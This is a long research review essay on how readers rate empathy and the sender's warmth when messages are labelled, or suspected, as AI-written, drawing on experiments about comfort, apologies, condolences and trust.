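Researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of beliefs about their author by varying the two independently. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) was an early study of this kind. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers then told them, truthfully or not, which of the two had written it. Bing Chat's words made participants feel more heard, but believing that the words came from AI made them feel less heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), participants with accurate labels felt equally heard by either source. The label effect, which is the drop in ratings when readers learn or believe that AI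 wrote the words, had roughly cancelled the advantage of the better text.

It did not do so in the medical study. Ruben and colleagues asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient, gave each of them one question and one answer, and varied both the real and the stated author. The average empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
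| ChatGPT wrote the answer | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician wrote the answer | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the stated author shifted ratings by about 0.3 points, while changing the text shifted them by about 1 point. ChatGPT's responses, when labeled as ChatGPT's, scored 0.72 points higher than physicians' responses labeled as physicians'. The researchers excluded more than a thousand recruits who failed checks such as naming the stated author, so these figures describe attentive readers. People who skim past a label would presumably react to it less.

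The largest project also kept the text constant, but did so by using only AI replies. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Matan Rubin, Perry and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In one, people wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed came from either an AI system or another participant. Those who thought a person had answered rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations higher on empathy and 0.43 higher on "positivity resonance", a measure of mutual warmth, energy and trust. The label effect appeared with short and long replies, different delays and different LLMs.

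Zhao (2025), who was not on the original team, also found this effect in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, which repeated the procedure with a newer model and 272 participants. Responses averaged 9.15 out of 10 for empathy when attributed to a person and 8.46 when attributed to AI, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. People still rated the responses very highly when they knew a machine had written them.

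Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a much smaller penalty for the AI label. They used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, 641 participants rated five pieces each. Some believed that people had written all five, some believed that AI had, and some had no information about the source. GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice on overall quality (by 0.41 standard deviations), cognitive empathy (0.50) and motivational empathy (0.34), and about the same on emotional empathy. The label made no significant difference to any of the four ratings.

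The second experiment, with 500 participants, put the label and a matching icon on every page. The AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and emotional empathy by 0.21, but had no significant effect on ratings of cognitive or motivational empathy. Festor and colleagues conclude that readers respond mainly to the language and that earlier work overstated the bias against AI.

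Festor and colleagues' data are closer to the earlier work than that conclusion suggests. In the first experiment, the AI label produced the lowest average for all four ratings, whether a person or GPT-4 had written the advice. None of these differences was significant at the strict 1% threshold the researchers used. In the second experiment, the drops in cognitive and motivational empathy would both have passed the usual 5% threshold. The labels in the first experiment were also easy to miss. The researchers excluded the 31% of participants who could not recall their instructions.

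Two features of the design would also tend to shrink the effect. Festor and colleagues chose texts that earlier readers had judged most likely to be written by a human, so the AI advice did not sound like AI. Participants were also judging advice about someone else's breakup, and a person who has just described her own has more reason to care who is answering.

### Choosing a person anyway

Ratings don't show whom people would rather turn to. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose. In the first three of their four studies, people imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a reply from one of two decks, truthfully labeled "HUMAN" and "AI".

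Participants picked the human deck 57% of the time in the first study (152 people), 58% in the second (196) and 62% in the third (195). Yet they rated the AI replies they picked as more empathic than the human ones, and said the AI replies made them feel more comforted, cared for and validated. In the first two studies, the gap was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a person or an AI should respond to each, knowing they would later receive replies to two of them. They chose a person 58% of the time, but still rated the AI replies as more empathic, by 0.26 points. AI therefore kept its lead when the problems were real, although the lead was smaller.

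A rate of about 60% shows a preference for people, but hardly a refusal to hear from AI. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, reports, however, that many participants waited for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply at once. Some chose to wait just for a person to read what they had written, without replying. The quality of human writing can't explain that choice, since they received nothing to read.

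### Four explanations

Readers may rate comfort lower once they learn AI wrote it because AI feels nothing, makes no effort, or offers no future relationship, or because they dislike machines. The experiments can partly separate these explanations.

Perry argued in 2023 that AI can learn the right words, but people who know that AI produced them can't sense that anyone is sharing their pain or joy. Tagesson and Stenseke quote and dispute her argument in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024). If she is right, labelling a reply as AI-written should lower its ratings most when the reply claims to share feelings or to care, and little when it only shows understanding. Rubin and colleagues tested this by prompting an LLM to stress one component of empathy at a time. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, replies that stressed understanding (cognitive empathy) scored almost the same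 under either label, whereas replies that stressed shared feeling (emotional empathy) or concern (motivational empathy) scored higher when they seemed to come from a person. Zhao also found a significant gap for emotional and motivational empathy but not for cognitive empathy. Festor and colleagues found the same gap for emotional empathy, but their results for motivational empathy are less clear.

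A machine's lack of feelings can't be the whole explanation. When participants in the medical study believed that a chatbot had written ChatGPT's answers, their rating of the information's quality fell from 4.19 to 3.94 and their trust fell from 3.94 to 3.58. A lack of feelings doesn't explain the lower quality rating, because it doesn't make information about a heart condition less accurate.

Perry's 2023 article also argued that because people have limited time and emotional energy, someone who spends them on you shows that you matter, while AI has nothing comparable to spend. Perry's 2026 conference abstract, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, reports experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder put in. The effort participants perceived in a human responder strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they reported.

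But in all four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants thought AI had put more effort into its replies than people had, by roughly 0.2 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have been judging how much work the text would have taken a person, or they may not have considered that the work was effortless for AI. Either way, it is hard to argue that they marked AI down for making too little effort.

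A narrower version of the argument is still plausible. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 more points of empathy for a human reply but only 0.59 for an AI reply. Readers seem to treat a person's effort as more meaningful. That would be reasonable, because a chatbot writes long, careful replies to everyone, so such a reply doesn't show that this particular user matters. However, these figures are correlations, and a reply may seem to have taken more effort simply because it moved the reader.

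Some people also prefer help that takes the helper no effort. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of ChatGPT users, quotes a 20-year-old man who had lost his father. He opened up more to ChatGPT because he didn't feel like a burden. A friend's effort may show that the friend cares, but a grieving person can find that effort hard to accept.

Perry's more recent *Empathy as a predictive signal* treats empathy as a forecast of how a relationship will go, and one that is less informative when empathy becomes "cheap, automated, or outsourced". Ong, the lead author of the review, similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy builds a relationship so that he can turn to the other person when he needs help later. A chatbot will also be available later, even at 2 a.m., but to anyone with an account.

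This explanation fits friendships well but not the label experiments, where the supposed human was usually an anonymous stranger whom the participant would never meet. A kind message from such a stranger offers no more prospect of a relationship than one from a chatbot, yet participants still preferred it. The people who waited for someone to read their story without replying had even less prospect of a relationship. Perry could answer that people learn to value empathy among family and friends and apply the habit to strangers. If so, the label effect should be much larger when the supposed sender is a friend. None of these experiments compared friends with strangers, so her account remains plausible but largely untested for AI that speaks in its own voice.

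Finally, people may just dislike hearing from machines. Wenger and colleagues accept that their result may reflect a general aversion to AI, since people also avoid its advice on dating, moral dilemmas and social problems. Such an aversion would explain why a chatbot label lowered every rating in the medical study, including the quality of the information. It also fits a participant's comment in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for coping with stress: "the fact that it was a chatbot made it annoying." Others had a more specific objection. One disliked its "mimicking empathy", and another did not trust software that can't feel emotions. One who knew the message was automated still found it "kind".

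A general dislike of machines doesn't explain why the label hardly mattered when replies only showed understanding. It also fits poorly with an experiment described by Tagesson and Stenseke, in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues told participants that an AI system had a caring motive, a manipulative motive or no motive. Those told it had a caring motive perceived it as more empathetic than the others did. People who simply disliked machines would have had little reason to respond to a machine's supposed intentions. The absence of feeling and concern therefore seems the best single explanation for why people rate comfort lower when they learn it came from AI, with a general distrust of AI accounting for some of the rest.

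### The case for artificial empathy

Defenders of artificial empathy think this debate pays too much attention to the giver. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, focuses on whether AI's expressions of empathy help the people who receive them, setting aside whether AI can really empathize. It notes that viewers become absorbed in the lives of fictional television characters, and that people often reveal more to a virtual agent than to a person because they are less afraid of being judged.

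They also argue that human empathy has faults that AI seems to lack. People avoid empathizing with strangers, get tired of it, favor their own ethnic or religious group, and bend rules for those they feel sorry for. When the researchers gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic psychology experiments, it showed none of these faults. This was an informal test of what one chatbot wrote, so it is weak evidence about how AI systems treat different people in practice. The point about availability doesn't depend on an experiment, since someone who is miserable at 3 a.m. may have no friend to call.

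The later studies partly support the defenders. AI replies with honest labels did as well as human replies in the experiment by Yin and colleagues and better in those by Ruben and Wenger. A 47-year-old ChatGPT user quoted in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* said that he "felt cared for and listened to", although he knew he wasn't talking to a human. Inzlicht and colleagues consider it dishonest and manipulative to offer AI empathy without saying what it is, so their proposal works only if people can still feel comforted when they know the source, as they evidently can.

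However, a reply can make a person feel cared for, calm them down and help them see a problem more clearly without being evidence that anyone cares about them. Both sides could be right, because the defenders have good evidence that AI can comfort people, while Perry's argument is mostly about what people learn from one another's empathy.

Tagesson and Stenseke challenge her more directly, arguing that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of it. A child benefits from a parent's empathy even if the child doubts it's genuine, and therapy could help people who avoid it because they distrust psychologists. They also expect attitudes to AI to change as the technology improves.

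On effort, Tagesson and Stenseke cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and, for instance, more likely to hug a member of another social group. They doubt that anyone would value such a hug less after learning that the hugger thought empathy was unlimited. This is a good objection to the idea that empathy must be scarce to be worth having. It is a weaker objection to the idea that empathy is informative, because the huggers could still have chosen not to hug anyone, while a chatbot that responds warmly to every message has no comparable alternative.

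They propose a personalized AI system that treats one person as more important than anyone else. They regard this as the real test of artificial empathy, since generic chatbots can't make anybody feel special. But such a system would be devoted to whoever set it up, so we could infer little about the user from its devotion. Parents also love whichever child they happen to have, and few people think less of their love for it, but a parent's love predicts years of meals, lifts and sleepless nights. A personalized AI system's future help would depend on its design and on the company that runs it.

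The defenders concede several risks. Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them. They worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy from AI will find their friends' sympathy disappointing, and that unconditional sympathy could encourage bad behavior, such as by validating a wish to exploit a partner. The template makes this last worry more concrete. Llama 3.1 validated the writer's feelings in 96% of its replies, so a user could learn very little from its validation about whether those feelings were justified. In a later essay, *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Cameron call themselves "cautious optimists" and deny being evangelists for AI.

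### Is the human competition too weak?

The comparisons may also overstate AI's advantage. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Mark Thornton notes that claims of AI's superiority come from experiments with short emotional passages and third-party raters. The human responses often come from undergraduates, paid online workers or strangers on Reddit. In several experiments, these people had to write sympathetic replies on request to someone they knew only from a paragraph. That tests how well they can perform empathy in writing, which is the part of empathy that LLMs do best. A friend would already know about, say, a father's illness, and might phone or come over instead of writing.

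Better human writers narrow the gap. For their third study, Wenger and colleagues replaced their research assistants' replies with a selection that included highly rated replies from online workers and replies from trained crisis responders. AI's lead in empathy fell from 0.83 points to 0.18, and participants chose the human deck more often than in any of the other studies. Some of that change may be due to the scenarios, half of which now described happy events, but the result suggests that a large part of AI's usual lead comes from comparing it with ordinary people.

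Even so, Ovsyannikova and colleagues, whose materials Wenger and colleagues borrowed, found that outside observers still rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of the crisis responders. So the objection can't rest on a lack of training alone. The objection is stronger when it concerns relationships, since Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared AI with human strangers rather than people the participants knew.

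A single reply is also an easy test for AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect that users won't notice the template the first few times but will after many conversations, when the replies may begin to sound clichéd. Ratings could then fall even without a label identifying the replies as AI-written. They could also rise if a chatbot remembered its user and adjusted its style, or if good experiences made people less averse to AI. Researchers could learn more by following people who turn to both a chatbot and a friend over several months, although they could no longer keep the wording the same for both.

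## What do readers conclude about a person who had AI write a kind message?

People usually think less of a friend who sends a condolence note written by AI than of one who seems to have written the same words unaided. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, readers who knew that AI had written a message called its sender "lazy" and "insincere", while those who thought a person had written it chose words such as "genuine" and "thoughtful", according to the University of Michigan. Vice's *Your friends will hate you if you use AI to write texts* reports similarly negative reactions to an imagined good friend in an Ohio State University study of 208 adults. The University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* reports that people who use AI for personal messages save time but may damage their reputations.

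These reactions have two possible explanations. One is that readers take AI use as evidence against the sender, because using AI to write a condolence note suggests that the sender doesn't care much, however kind the words are. The other is that AI use only makes the message weaker evidence of the sender's kindness. Readers can't tell how much of the kindness came from the sender, so they give less credit for it, without thinking any worse of the sender than before.

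In the earlier example, a thoughtful, unaided note raised a bereaved woman's confidence that her colleague cared from 60% to 86%. If learning that the colleague used AI only makes the note weaker evidence of care, its likelihood ratio falls from 4 toward 1, and her confidence falls toward 60% but not below it. If she takes the use of AI as a sign that the colleague doesn't care, the ratio can drop below 1. A ratio of 0.5 would leave her 43% confident, which is lower than before she received the note.

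Both explanations predict that an AI-written thank-you earns the sender less credit than an unaided one, so the findings above fit either. Unfriendly messages provide a better test. If using AI counts against people, someone who uses it to blame a friend should seem even colder than someone who blames the friend unaided. If AI only makes a message weaker evidence about its sender, blame written with AI should damage the sender's reputation less than unaided blame.

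### Apologies, thanks, brags and blame

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Pranav Khadpe, Kimi Wenzel and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran this test in two studies, with 399 American participants in total. Participants imagined that they and a friend called John belonged to a group that organized neighborhood events. Either John or the participant had helped the other plan a fair, and the group had harshly criticized the helper's suggestions. John then sent the participant a message, which was an apology saying he guessed he had messed up if he was the helper, or a complaint ending "I trusted your suggestions, and now I'm worried" if the participant was.

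GPT-4 wrote both messages. Half of the participants saw a line beneath the text disclosing that John had written parts of it with the help of AI, and the other half did not.

The first study, with 119 participants, measured how diagnostic of warmth or coldness each message seemed. Participants rated how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John had, on a scale from 1 to 9, and then did the same for a cold person. Khadpe and colleagues combined the two ratings into a "signal-validity score":

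Signal validity for warmth = *W* / (*W* + *C*)

Here *W* is the rating for a warm person and *C* is the rating for a cold one. A participant who answered 6 and 2 would give the message a score of 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 0.50 means the ratings are equal, so the message doesn't distinguish warm people from cold ones. A score below 0.50 means the message is evidence of coldness. Because the ratings start at 1, the score can't go below 0.1 or above 0.9.

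| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.50 |

With no label, the apology suggested a warm sender and the blame a cold one. With the label, neither suggested anything.

Treating the ratings as probabilities turns these scores into rough likelihood ratios, although a 9-point scale doesn't really measure probability. A score of 0.75 means a warm person is about three times as likely as a cold one to send the message, and 0.50 means the two are equally likely. A reader who began 60% confident that John was warm would be 82% confident after the unlabeled apology and still 60% confident after the labeled one.

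The result for the apology alone fits two explanations. The label may have made the words uninformative, or the words may have stayed as informative as before while John's use of AI counted against him just enough to cancel their effect, with a likelihood ratio of one-third. But if AI use were that damaging, it should have hurt him just as much when he blamed his friend, and the score for blame would have dropped from 0.39 to about 0.18 rather than rising to 0.50.

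That rise was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21), but the fall for the apology was (*p* < 0.001). Each group had only about 30 people, and the test corrected for comparing every pair of groups. The published averages and spreads imply that comparing only the two blame groups would have given a result close to the usual 5% threshold, so the result is inconclusive. The first study gives good evidence that the label didn't make blame look worse, but only weak evidence that it made blame look milder.

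The second study measured directly how warm John seemed. Each of its 280 participants saw one of four messages, with or without the label, which made eight groups of 33 to 36 people. The new messages were a thank-you for the participant's help and a brag in which John called himself "the mastermind behind the best parts of the plan." Participants rated him from 1 to 7 on eight traits, including kind, trustworthy, cold and unfriendly, and the researchers reversed the scores for the negative traits before averaging. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance.

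| John's message | Warmth, no label | Warmth, AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The falls for thanks and apologies were both significant, but the small rises for brags and blame were not. Groups of this size are too small to reliably detect a change of 0.2 points, but they would very probably have revealed a fall as large as the one for apologies. John's ratings for the unfriendly messages also had room to fall, since 4.08 is about the middle of the scale. So it seems that a person who uses AI mainly loses the credit they would have earned for being kind, and that using AI doesn't make everyone look colder.

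The label didn't remove all of that credit. John still seemed a little warmer after a labeled apology than after labeled blame, but the gap was 0.53 points, compared with 1.75 without labels.

The messages used in the study limit what we can conclude from it. John's complaint was milder than what most people have heard from a friend. Hardly anyone would need help to write the apology, a short, casual text that began with "Hey!", so readers may have found the use of AI stranger than they would in a long condolence letter. Participants were also judging an imaginary friend. They might be more forgiving of a real friend whose kindness they had seen many times, or they might be more hurt.

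Participants also rated how intelligent, skillful and hard-working John seemed, and the AI label lowered his average competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09. The drop did not differ significantly between kind and unfriendly messages. Participants therefore treated AI use as evidence against John's ability, whereas it only made a kind message a weaker sign of his warmth.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest that the loss of warmth occurs because people expect someone who feels grateful or sorry to find it easy to say so. They later suggest that the effort of putting a feeling into words makes it credible. These ideas seem to conflict, but both can be true if apologizing takes everyone some effort and sincere people less, as in Spence's model.

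### When the message is hostile

If AI help also weakens what readers conclude about the sender of an unfriendly message, it could protect relationships. Khadpe and colleagues cite Hohenstein and Jung, who found that when a conversation went badly, people held the sender less responsible if they knew AI had helped with the messages. Hohenstein and Jung compared AI to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A manager who believed this might write thank-you notes without AI and use an LLM to write complaints.

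Research from the University of Michigan suggests that the protection may be weaker than this. In *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, Dunn (2026) reported for the radio station WEMU in December that readers tend to doubt an AI-written message's authenticity more when it is positive than when it is negative. AI involvement therefore doesn't seem to weaken every message by the same amount.

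LLMs tend to be polite, so even a careless instruction will usually produce something pleasant. A hostile message is more likely to have been requested. Readers who know this can reasonably treat an AI-written insult as better evidence of what the sender wanted to say than an AI-written compliment, which may reflect only the software's default politeness. This matches Fiske and colleagues' point that cold behavior is more diagnostic than warm behavior.

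The Michigan finding is compatible with the results about John because a message's authenticity is a separate question from its sender's warmth. A reader may decide that a complaint is genuine without concluding that the person who made it is cold. But neither result is good evidence that AI softens hostile messages, and the evidence that it weakens kind ones is much stronger.

Even if the small improvement for blame is real, it could have another cause. Some participants thought John had used AI because the topic was sensitive, and one thought he was "struggling with how to convey his emotions on a tough subject." A person who gets help with a complaint may be trying not to hurt the recipient. The use of AI would then be evidence in the sender's favor, which neither explanation allows for.

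### How much help the sender had

Most people who use AI to write don't hand over the whole message, and readers seem to care how much of it the sender kept. Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, ran three studies in which people imagined a conflict with a colleague who then apologized. When the colleague chose to use AI tools, participants found the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive. It didn't help if the colleague admitted to using the tools. (Being found out may be worse. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, according to Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*.)

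However, a colleague who used only one of three available tools did not seem less authentic. Glikson and Asscher suggest that limited use signals that the final wording is still close to what the person originally meant. This fits the idea that AI use weakens a message as evidence about its sender, because a message that is mostly the sender's own should still reveal most of what it would have revealed without AI. It fits less well with the idea that any use of AI reflects badly on a person.

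This result may not apply more widely, for two reasons. Participants may have given the colleague credit for turning down two tools, which someone reading an email normally wouldn't know about. The setting also provided an innocent reason for getting help, since people in a multilingual workplace often have to apologize in a language that isn't their own. That reason wouldn't apply to a native speaker who has ChatGPT write an apology to a spouse.

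Other studies agree that the amount of AI help matters, but not that a little is harmless. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes research on routine workplace emails in which about 40% of respondents considered a supervisor sincere after heavy AI help, compared with more than 80% after light help. Readers still found the emails polished and professional, so poor writing does not explain why they thought less of the supervisors. In experiments by Cao and Li that Lee also describes, messages seemed less sincere when the signs of AI involvement were clearer.

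A reader usually can't see how much help a sender had. The label on John's messages referred to "parts" of the text, which could have meant a corrected comma or the words of regret themselves. Participants had to guess, and wrong guesses may explain some of the credit he lost. A sender who says "I wrote this and had ChatGPT fix my grammar" leaves the reader less to guess, provided the reader believes it.

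### Florists, search engines and ChatGPT

People borrowed kind words long before LLMs existed. They copied verses out of books, bought printed cards and asked florists what to write. If readers care only about what the words reveal about the sender, it shouldn't matter much whether they came from a florist or a chatbot, because either way they reveal little about what the sender feels.

In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) asked participants to evaluate messages about either the birth of a child or a diagnosis of terminal illness, which were attributed to a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. Participants rated messages most highly when they seemed to come from someone emotionally close. Perceived authenticity and "moral respect", meaning recognition of the other person's dignity, fell most when participants believed that ChatGPT had written the message.

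In the first experiment, participants rated each message, learned its source and rated it again. This order makes the change easy to measure, but it also makes it fairly obvious that the researchers are interested in the source, so some people may have lowered their ratings because they thought they were supposed to. The second experiment avoids this problem by naming the source at the start.

Dorigoni and Giardino use the term "authenticity valley" for the drop when a message that seemed heartfelt turns out to have an artificial or impersonal source. They think readers unconsciously imagine a caring person behind moving words and feel let down when there isn't one. This is plausible, but they didn't vary how human the source seemed, so they can't show that this causes the drop.

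The view that AI only weakens evidence doesn't easily explain why ChatGPT ranked last, since the florist and Google also supply words that the sender didn't write. Readers may simply dislike AI, as some seemed to in the experiments where it spoke in its own voice. Convention may also explain part of the difference. People know that florists suggest wording, and the card comes with flowers that somebody chose and paid for. A florist is also a person, who might feel some sympathy while writing. If convention is most of the explanation, ChatGPT's disadvantage should shrink as people get used to it. The ratings were also of the messages rather than the senders, and a reader can find a message inauthentic while still thinking well of the friend who sent it.

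Corporate apologies raise the same question, though hardly anyone expects them to be personal. The University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* reports that people found a company's crisis statement more credible, and the company more trustworthy, when they believed a human had written it. The researchers also wanted to know whether it mattered if the response was sympathetic, apologetic or purely informational, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*.

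Most readers presumably realize that a press officer drafts such statements and that the chief executive may barely read them. An AI label therefore removes very little evidence about the executive's feelings, so the loss of credibility must have another cause. Readers may think that a human author would check the facts and could be held to account for them, or that a company that won't pay someone to write its apology isn't taking the crisis seriously. In the second case, the company's choice to use AI is evidence against it, whatever the statement said.

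Readers' conclusions probably depend on what they think the sender owed them. A friend who sends a casual text owes very little, so using AI only makes the text less informative. A university that writes to its students after a shooting owes them some attention, and the students at Vanderbilt took the message's credit to ChatGPT as proof that they hadn't received it. They ended up thinking less of the deans' office than if it had never written. Nobody has run an experiment that compares an AI-written condolence with silence in both situations, though it would be fairly simple to do.

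### Must the sender do it personally?

Some philosophers think that the recipient of an AI-written apology loses more than evidence about the sender. They argue that certain acts in a relationship have value only if a particular person performs them. It doesn't matter who fixes a leaking sink, but if a man has insulted his sister, his more articulate neighbor can't apologize in his place.

Authenticity usually means that what people express matches what they feel. By that standard, a man who is sorry could send his sister an apology written by an LLM and still be authentic, provided that it described his feelings accurately. "Second-person authenticity" is a standard that the other person in the relationship applies, in this case the sister, who wants to know whether the apology came from him.

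A thought experiment shows how this claim differs from the arguments about signals. Suppose the sister could read her brother's mind and knew he was sorry. She would need no more evidence, so according to signalling theory it shouldn't matter to her who wrote his apology, or whether he apologized at all. Many people would still feel he owed her one. If they are right, an apology is partly something one person gives another, and its value doesn't come only from what it reveals.

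It is hard to say which part of the act has to be the brother's own, but it can't be the choice of words. Couples who marry with vows that somebody else wrote centuries ago are still making those vows themselves. Mourners read other people's poems at funerals, and a person who apologizes through an interpreter has still apologized.

A defender of second-person authenticity can reply that these cases leave the important part to the speaker. The couple consent to the marriage themselves, and the mourner picks a poem because it fits the person who died. In an apology, the important part is arguably working out what one did wrong and accepting responsibility. A man who tells an LLM "I humiliated my sister in front of her children, help me say that I know it" has already done this. If he instead pastes in her angry message and asks for a reply that will calm her down, he hasn't done it, and he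 may apologize for something he doesn't understand.

That distinction fits the finding that a colleague can use one tool without seeming less sincere. It also means the apology's value depends on something the sister can't observe, since both men might send her the same text. She can find out by asking her brother what he is sorry for.

People who defend the use of AI say that getting help can itself show care. Someone who worries about saying the wrong thing to a grieving friend may ask a sibling for advice, write four drafts and then ask an LLM which one sounds least clumsy. A person who didn't care would have sent the first draft or nothing. On this view, the sender sought help because they cared, so it would be perverse to count it against them.

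Many readers seem to see it that way. In their second study, Khadpe and colleagues asked the 139 participants who had seen an AI label why they thought John had used AI, and sorted their answers into five categories. Some answers fell into two categories, so the counts add up to 145.

| Reason that participants gave | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| John needed help finding the right words | 73 |
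| The topic was sensitive | 30 |
| He wanted to save time | 22 |
| He was lazy | 11 |
| He had little regard for the recipient | 9 |

In about seven in ten answers, participants said John wanted help with the wording or with a delicate subject. The researchers counted laziness as a lack of competence, which is debatable, since one participant wondered whether John was "simply too lazy to care." But even if laziness counts as a lack of warmth, only 20 of the 145 answers included anything unkind about his character. This is further evidence against the idea that readers see AI use as a sign of indifference.

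Yet these same participants rated John about a point less warm when he used AI to thank them or apologize. They could be charitable about why he needed help and still give him less credit for the result. These judgments are compatible because a reader who thinks "he probably couldn't find the words" accepts that John felt something, but learns less about how strongly he felt it than if he had found some words of his own.

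Getting help with a message is good evidence of care only if caring people seek help more often than others do. That is probably true when the help comes from another person. Asking a mutual friend how to apologize means admitting what happened, which is embarrassing, and few people would do it for a relationship they didn't value. Asking an LLM is private and takes seconds, so it appeals equally to an anxious friend who wants to get the note exactly right and to one who just wants to finish it quickly.

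Khadpe and colleagues suggest that messaging software could show the effort a sender put into a message, such as the time spent on it or the struggle to find the right words, instead of attaching the same AI label to everyone's messages. The recipient could then see that an anxious friend had written four drafts. But once people knew that the software was timing them, they could leave a message open to appear to have spent longer on it, and recipients would soon need to be as sceptical of the display as of the words. Senders can do something similar without new software by telling the recipient what they found hard to say and why they asked for help. An LLM could write that explanation too, but the recipient can ask about it the next time they talk.

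## Do readers suspect AI when nobody mentions it?

In most experiments so far, readers don't suspect AI when nobody mentions it. Readers who get no hint about who wrote a message judge its sender about as favorably as readers who know the sender wrote all of it. Almost no real messages come with a note about AI, so the penalties in the previous section apply only if something else makes the reader think of AI.

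### Four versions of one email

The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and Molnar, who ran two experiments with more than 1,300 Americans in total. In the first, 647 people imagined getting one of four emails from someone called Alex: a thank-you from a close friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, at about 230 words each, but neither the study's title nor its instructions mentioned AI.

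After reading the email, about a quarter of the participants rated Alex immediately. The others first read a short description of AI chatbots, then learned that Alex had written the email alone, that a chatbot had generated all of it, or that it could be either. Everyone rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, including sincere, trustworthy, intelligent and thoughtful. Zhu and Molnar standardized the ratings and averaged them into one score, where 0 is roughly the average for all participants.

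| What participants knew about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The top two scores do not differ significantly. Participants who knew nothing about the email's origin gave Alex full credit for writing it, although ChatGPT had written it.

Zhu and Molnar used the third group to estimate how likely people thought it was that Alex had used AI. They assumed that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the impressions formed by readers who know the answer:

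*I*<sub>uncertain</sub> = (1 − *p*) × *I*<sub>human</sub> + *p* × *I*<sub>AI</sub>

Here *p* is the probability the reader gives to AI. Solving for it gives (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or a little over 19%. The same formula gives about zero for the group that knew nothing. Since Zhu and Molnar assigned people to groups at random, both groups presumably had similar beliefs about how common AI is. But only the group that had just read about chatbots seems to have applied those beliefs to Alex.

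Zhu and Molnar call the impressions in both groups "overly positive", because 46% of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 46% counts people rather than messages and includes light editing, whereas the question about Alex was whether a chatbot had written everything. On average, participants had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), so a guess of 19% for a single email may not be naive, though a guess of zero is harder to defend. The right figure could also be much higher, because a polished email of 230 words is more likely to come from a chatbot than a text about dinner.

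Readers who often used AI were no more suspicious than those who never did. Molnar reported in The Conversation that when nobody mentioned AI, people who used generative AI at least every other day formed essentially the same impressions of senders as people who never used it. The frequent users were slightly more lenient toward senders they knew had used AI.

### Trust as the default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed truth-default theory to explain why people are so easy to lie to. According to Levine, people normally accept what others tell them without considering that it might be false. They consider it only when something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that conflicts with known facts, or a warning from a third party. Levine thinks this habit is sensible because most people are honest most of the time, and nobody could hold a conversation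 while checking every sentence. People who try to spot lies from a speaker's manner are right only about 54% of the time, so they usually discover lies later, from evidence or a confession.

The theory fits Zhu and Molnar's results if readers also assume by default that whoever signed a message wrote it. An AI-written thank-you from a friend contains nothing to trigger suspicion, because it makes sense and describes a favor that happened. Telling participants that a chatbot might have written the email works like a third party's warning. Applying the theory to authorship stretches it somewhat, since Levine wrote about false statements and every sentence in an AI-written thank-you may be true.

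Zhu and Molnar consider three other explanations for why readers are so trusting:

- Readers may not know what AI can write. But participants who said they knew a lot about AI formed much the same impressions as those who knew little.
- Readers may think it is worse to doubt a sincere sender than to be fooled by an insincere one, and so presume innocence.
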